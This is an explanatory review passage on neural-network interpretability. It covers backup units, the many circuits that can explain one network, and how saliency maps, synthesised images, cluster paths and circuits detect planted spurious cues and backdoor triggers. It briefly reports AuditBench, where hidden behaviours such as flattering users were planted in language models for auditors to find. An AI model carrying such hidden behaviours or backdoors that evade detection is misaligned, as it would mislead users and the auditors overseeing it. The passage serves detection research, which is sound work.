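In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that "backup" units oppose the removed unit all along, rather than waiting for it to fail, and that removing it merely releases them. The cat scorer works this way, since a1 has a weight of −2 into b2 even when nothing is removed. The researchers tested the idea on four language models that judged statements true or false. Instead of removing the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, they changed those neurons' signal in steps. Of 81 later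 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, 52 against the signal and 16 with it. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. The researchers had chosen the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the 52 to 16 split may not hold elsewhere.

On this view, zeros, averages and values from other inputs are different strengths of the same intervention. This explains why halving a1 on the complete face lowers y but removing it does not, so a test that only removes a1 would miss y's dependence on it.

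Rushing and Nanda point out that a search for a circuit only needs to identify which components matter, not how much. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation will rarely hide them, though it may cause errors about borderline ones. Removing units in combination would catch more of these cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

### Many circuits for one network

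Backup routes are one reason different circuits can explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in a small network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each got every answer right on its own.

They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. This gave 45,543 complete interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's steps should. They found another 159 perfect matches this way, some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they describe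 different computations or put the same computation in different units.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR is an extreme case because its four possible inputs rule out few explanations. Training one network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that richer tasks constrain them more. But Yavuz also found alternatives in pretrained language models. The models answered questions with a hidden middle step, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his uncle, Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question about the hero, then repeated this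 with all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

| Model | Questions on which the 12 neurons changed the answer to the middle step | Of these, questions on which two non-overlapping subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably. So these neurons can change an answer, but the experiment doesn't show that each subset separately computes the middle step.

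### Choosing between explanations

One reply is that several explanations can be useful at once. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on how much detail they leave out. At one extreme, a circuit is an interpretation of itself. This reply works for descriptions at different levels of detail, such as "detects two ears" and the formula for a1. It doesn't resolve the conflicts in the XOR network, where all the explanations had the same purpose and level of detail. Someone who wants to repair a network also needs to know which units to change.

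Interventions on the intact network can rule out many candidates. For the complete face, cutting the cat scorer's connection from a1 to b1 reduces y to 0, while cutting the one from a2 to b2 changes nothing, so only the pair a1 and b1 describes the route the full scorer used. Methods that exclude dead units give the same answer here. The 85 XOR circuits only had to work on their own, so some of them might fail such a test. But the 159 matches had already passed one kind of intervention test, so interventions alone don't always leave a single explanation.

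When several explanations fit the existing results, testing their predictions on new inputs can tell them apart. For example, the claim that the scorer outputs the larger of a1 and a2 is correct for all eight faces on which each feature is either fully visible or absent. But for a face with both ears at 0.75 and clear whiskers, the claim predicts 1, while y is 0.5, because a1 is large enough to suppress b2 but too small to produce a full score. The correct prediction that a second "Mary" would cause errors in GPT-2 small was a test of this kind.

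Studies from 2026 disagree about whether different circuits in language models compute different things. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task of copying earlier text, using groups of common and rare words. The circuits looked different, but connections found for only one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules, so the tests weren't simply too weak to find one. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

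*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The disagreement may arise because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the words, while changing the analysis can alter the task itself, as it did in Miller's experiments.

Other work tries to make the choice of circuit more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit, and it presents a method with guarantees against this. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only connections that appear in most runs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on Mueller's benchmark. A stable result is reproducible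 but not necessarily complete. For example, a method that always returned a1 and b1 would be stable but still miss the whiskers.

A circuit may also be stable across inputs but not specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across inputs, but circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but changed from one input to another.

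## Which kind of explanation finds a planted fault?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies. Planting a fault gives researchers a known answer to test against. They train a network to rely on something irrelevant, such as a coloured square, confirm that it does, and then check which explanations reveal the fault. This lets them judge a heat map, a synthesised picture and a pathway by the same standard.

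Some planted faults are spurious cues. These appear with one class in the training data, so the network learns the cue as well as the object, or instead of it. Other planted faults are trojans, also called backdoors. A trojan is a trigger that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer, while its behaviour on images without the trigger hardly changes.

We can plant a trigger in the cat scorer by adding an input x4 for a sticker in the corner and a unit t = ReLU(x4 − 0.5). We then change the score to y = b1 + b2 + 2t.

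| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | t | y | Gradient for the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0): complete face | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1): complete face and sticker | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1): sticker only | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A sticker alone now scores as high as a cat. But on a photograph without a sticker, the gradient for x4 is zero and t is inactive, so neither a saliency map nor a pathway of active units would show the fault. A search for an image that maximises y would add the sticker if the starting noise put x4 above 0.5, but not otherwise.

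### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user has no reason to look for. They used hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. The training images of one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

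The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. The scores measure visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
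| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it only somewhat less when the network ignores it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient even highlighted the tag more when the network ignored it, scoring 0.76 on the normal network and 0.71 on the faulty one.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning on untagged images. The last row only partly supports this, because most of its scores are low, so the two networks' maps differed. However, two normal networks can also produce different maps, and a difference on an untagged image doesn't show that the problem is a tag.

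Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, also rated how strongly they would recommend a network for use, from 1 to 5. Among people not warned about cues, the median rating for a faulty network was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none, and no group clearly rejected it. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores from TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV can only test a cue that someone already suspects, and even then it could not detect the blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

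The false alarms may arise because saliency methods favour conspicuous parts of an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, some with it on half of each class, and some without it. The first group learned to rely on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer predicted the class.

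In all three groups, five saliency methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure. For networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had predicted the class explained only 2 to 3%. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, for both groups trained with watermarks, integrated gradients gave the area less importance with a watermark than without one. This is probably because the usual all-zero baseline is white in the reversed encoding, so a watermark that brightens the image brings it closer to the baseline.

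They conclude that the maps mostly reflect the image rather than what the network learned. This may be slightly overstated, because a watermark can affect a network that never learned to use it. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark, so highlighting it was not entirely wrong. But an auditor who sees a highlighted watermark can't tell whether the network uses it as evidence for "dog".

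Neither study tested Grad-CAM, but a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compared it with a gradient map. The network had learned to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of "automobile". When the square was present, the map's peak fell on it in 96% of images for the gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. When the square was absent, the peak still fell in that corner in 56% of images for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM can therefore expose a cue that is absent from the image, at least when the cue has a fixed position and the network also treats an empty corner as evidence.

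### Heat maps and synthesised images

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. Four were small patches, such as a smiley that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada". The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

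They first tested 16 saliency methods on an easy task, with the patch visible in every image, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Occlusion suits this task because covering the patch removes the fault.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that synthesise or assemble images to reveal a trigger, without access to any image known to contain it. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly at most half the time with any method, and no method worked in general for style triggers. Casper and colleagues argue that synthesis achieves more with less information, since it needs no examples of the trigger. This is an advantage, but the study scored saliency maps by position and synthesised images by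 people's answers, so it doesn't show which would help people more.

Most of these methods target the score of the wrong class rather than a single filter. Two of them visualised ten units from the second-to-last layer, and people did worse with these pictures than with pictures of the class score. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together recognise a trigger, and that many of the selected units had little to do with it.

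How they chose the units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary photographs and kept the ten that raised the wrong class's score most. In the cat scorer, t is zero on an image without a sticker, so doubling it changes nothing, and this procedure would miss the one unit that matters. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful pictures of the right filters would be.

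*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up in which one entry beat the earlier study's best success rate of 49%. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers, given the class each one produced. Two of the five entries named all four, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

One of these two entries trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the error. The other, TextCAVs, makes concept vectors from words instead of photographs, using CLIP and one additional trained layer. It ranks words by how much more sensitive the faulty network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. A program can test a long list of words this way, so nobody has to guess beforehand that the fault involves, for example, spoons. But the automatic version needs a network without the fault for comparison, which an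 auditor may not have.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested both kinds of picture on the same networks. They compared 24 altered ResNet-50s with 12 ordinary ones that differed only in their random seeds. Alongside four saliency methods, they tested caricatures, which are images synthesised to reproduce the pattern of activations that a photograph causes in one layer. For each photograph, they computed

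anomaly score = (average distance from the altered network's picture to the ordinary networks' pictures) / (average distance among the ordinary networks' pictures)

A network counted as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every ordinary network. Every method detected most of the networks with drastic changes, such as training on noisy images, but those networks usually had low accuracy anyway. The table shows how many of the subtler faults each method detected.

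| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Class number printed on training images (4) | One class missing from training (3) | Faces blurred in training (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither saliency maps nor caricatures were better overall at finding planted faults. An ordinary network would have the highest of 13 scores by chance about one time in 13, so a single detection is weak evidence.

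Detecting a fault also doesn't identify it. In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt used the same score to pick out the images on which a network behaves abnormally. For backdoors, the saliency methods had AUCs between 0.94 and 1, while caricatures ranged from 0.37 to 0.93, depending on the layer and the network. Saliency maps were better for detecting a trigger that was already in the picture, and caricatures for showing from ordinary photographs that a backdoor existed.

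### Paths made of clusters

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, describe a whole layer's activations with a single number. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a set of training images through the network and record the activations A of a few chosen layers.
2. In each layer, use k-means clustering to divide the images into K groups with similar activations, and save the centre cₖ of each group.
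3. For a new image, find the nearest centre in each layer, which is the k that minimises ‖A − cₖ‖².
4. Write down the numbers in order, such as 2→5→1. This is the image's cluster path.

Suppose the cat scorer's first layer has cluster centres at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), numbered 0 to 2, and its second layer has centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), numbered 0 and 1. The complete face then has the path 0→0, ears alone have 1→0, and whiskers alone have 2→1. A cluster path is a looser explanation than a chain of connected units because its numbers describe the state of each layer but not the connections between layers. For example, the path 0→0 doesn't show that a1 suppressed b2.

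To test the method, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network on photographs of cats and dogs. They added a coloured square to each photograph, and 90% of the time it was red for cats and blue for dogs. The network was 96.5% accurate on similar test images but only 54% accurate when the colours were random, so it had learned almost nothing about the animals. They clustered four layers into 2, 2, 2 and 3 groups. Nearly all of the 10,000 images followed one of three paths.

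| Cluster path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours, about 80–90 images each |

The exceptions are the most informative part, because most blue squares were on dogs and a network that recognised dogs would produce a similar first row. At least 50 cats with blue squares followed the "dog" path, and at least 36 dogs with red squares followed the "cat" path, so these images were grouped by colour rather than by animal.

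The paths contain less information than their length suggests. The first three numbers in each path are either 0→1→1 or 1→0→0, so they only distinguish blue squares from all others. Red squares are distinguished from the remaining colours in the last layer, which consists of the two class scores.

The study also reports weighted purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path. It was 0.96 with the original colours and 0.54 with random ones. These figures almost match the network's accuracy, so purity adds little to what an accuracy test had already shown.

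### Did the paths find more than the heat maps?

Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied two other kinds of explanation to the same network. Deep k-nearest neighbours finds the training images with the most similar activations in each layer. When an image had a red square, more than 90% of its 75 nearest neighbours in every layer tested also had one. For rarer colours such as green, few neighbours matched.

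Four gradient-based saliency methods also found the cue. In the published examples, nearly all the importance fell inside the square when it was red or blue, but was scattered across the image when the square was green or cyan. A green square is about as conspicuous as a red one, so these maps seem to reflect what the network learned, unlike those in the watermark study. However, the comparison rests on a few pictures rather than a count over many images.

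All three approaches found the fault, so the test gives no reason to prefer paths. The test was also easy because the researchers knew the cue, there were only two classes, and the network relied on a bright square for almost every decision. A person looking at images grouped by path would almost certainly notice the colours. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the links between layers as "statistical correlation as opposed to causal", and they recommend using cluster paths alongside other methods.

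In a harder task, a network classified celebrity portraits as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. Faithfulness was measured by training a second model, a random forest, to predict the network's answer from the cluster path alone.

| What the second model received | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Whole path, 5 clusters in the last layer | 81% |
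| Whole path, 10 clusters in the last layer | 88% |
| Whole path, 15 clusters in the last layer | About 90% |

The earlier layers clearly help the prediction, but this doesn't show that the network followed the path. The last layer contains the five class scores, which determine the answer, so the 71% measures how much information clustering discarded. The earlier layers restore some of that information, and so do additional clusters in the last layer. Faithfulness here means that the path predicts the output. This is a weaker standard than the one applied to circuits, which are tested with interventions.

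The study's summary reports 96% agreement between an image's path before and after adding random noise. The detailed results show at least 97% for mild noise and 90% for stronger noise, where the network was still 93% accurate. After small rotations, shifts and changes of size, agreement fell as low as 77% while accuracy stayed above 90%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see such changes in path as an early warning that the network is becoming unreliable. The changes may also be a side effect of clustering, since an image near the border between two groups can switch groups when its activations barely change.

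The hair-colour paths also suggested faults that nobody had planted. One "grey hair" path contained mostly men in formal suits. One "blond" path contained portraits with warm backgrounds, including several people with brown hair whom the network had labelled blond. Running the network again with different backgrounds would show whether the warm backgrounds caused the errors.

A rare path can also be a warning sign. A variant of the method flags images whose paths were rare in training. It separated familiar from unfamiliar kinds of image with an average AUC of 0.97 on three datasets, while the best competing method scored from 0.79 to 0.96. The researchers chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images that was also one of the seven test sets, which may have improved the variant's results slightly. Like the detection of adversarial images from routing gates, this variant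 shows that an image is unusual but doesn't explain the prediction.

### Circuits and real faults

Other path methods have also found faults. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) traced backdoors to paths of neurons that were decisive in changing the prediction, then used these paths to generate images that reproduce the error, all without clean training data. More recent studies look for cues that networks picked up from ordinary training. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with known cues and found the cue in the circuit each time, such as graffiti for "freight car". It traced each circuit on an image that contained the cue, so it did not test whether the method can find unknown cues.

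Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a cross-layer transcoder on a vision transformer and look for features that are strongly linked to a class but rarely active on its images. This search doesn't require choosing an image first. It picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

They then tried to stop a classifier from using a known cue, the background, which it partly relies on to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They traced circuits on one set of images with water behind the birds and another with land, and replaced each feature found in only one of the two sets with its average.

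| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Newer sparse autoencoder (BatchTopK) | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE, which edits concepts in the last layer | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Circuit from a cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The gain for waterbirds is large, and the small loss for landbirds suggests that the network didn't just predict "waterbird" more often. Results for landbirds on water would have tested this more directly. Using the procedure also requires knowing which images show land and which show water, so it can repair a fault someone has already identified but does not discover one.

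No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare saliency maps, pictures of single filters and traced pathways on the same planted fault. Kroeger and Bindschaedler compare saliency maps with paths but leave out filters, while Chen and colleagues compare circuits only with other concept-based methods. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants cues in classifiers that combine images and text, but compares its method for locating them only with methods that score the input. We therefore do not yet know which level of explanation is best at finding a fault.

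Tests on language models suggest that such a comparison should also include methods that don't look inside the network. *AuditBench* (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user, in 56 language models. An automated auditor did best with tools that only generate varied prompts and examine the answers, although tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Casper and colleagues also point out that image networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find.

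### What each method costs

The methods differ as much in what people have to supply as in computing time.

| Method | Work before the first explanation | Work for each explanation | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map or Grad-CAM | None | One backward pass | Usually an image that contains the cue |
| Occlusion | None | One run for each position of the square | An image that contains the cue |
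| Caricature | None | 512 search steps for each layer | Ordinary networks for comparison |
| TCAV | Train a concept vector | One backward pass for each image of the class | Example images of the suspected cue |
| TextCAVs | Train one layer | One backward pass for each image of the class | A list of words and a healthy network |
| Cluster path | Cluster the activations of thousands of images | One run and a search for the nearest centres | Someone to see what the images on a path share |
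| Circuit from a cross-layer transcoder | Train the transcoder | Backward passes between features | Someone to interpret the features |

Unlike Network Dissection, these methods don't need outlines of objects. Gradient maps take by far the least computation. To check one network with caricatures, Denain and Steinhardt used seven layers and 50 photographs, which comes to 179,200 search steps, each with its own forward and backward pass. Gradient maps of the same photographs would need one forward and backward pass per photograph, or 50 in total.

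Cluster paths take time to set up but little time to use afterwards. The four layers of the hair-colour network have a total of 4,293 activations, so five centres per layer require storing about 21,000 numbers. Deep k-nearest neighbours would store the activations of all 10,000 images, or about 43 million numbers, but it is usually faster to set up. With the example settings that Kroeger and Bindschaedler give, clustering takes roughly 14 times as many operations as setting up deep k-nearest neighbours.

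The larger drawback of cluster paths is the time people spend looking at pictures. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, 150,000 images followed 28,712 different paths through four clustered layers, or about five images per path. A language model generated possible names for the clusters, but checking even the 1,000 most common paths would have covered only 47% of the images. A fault that affects few images could easily be in the paths left unchecked.
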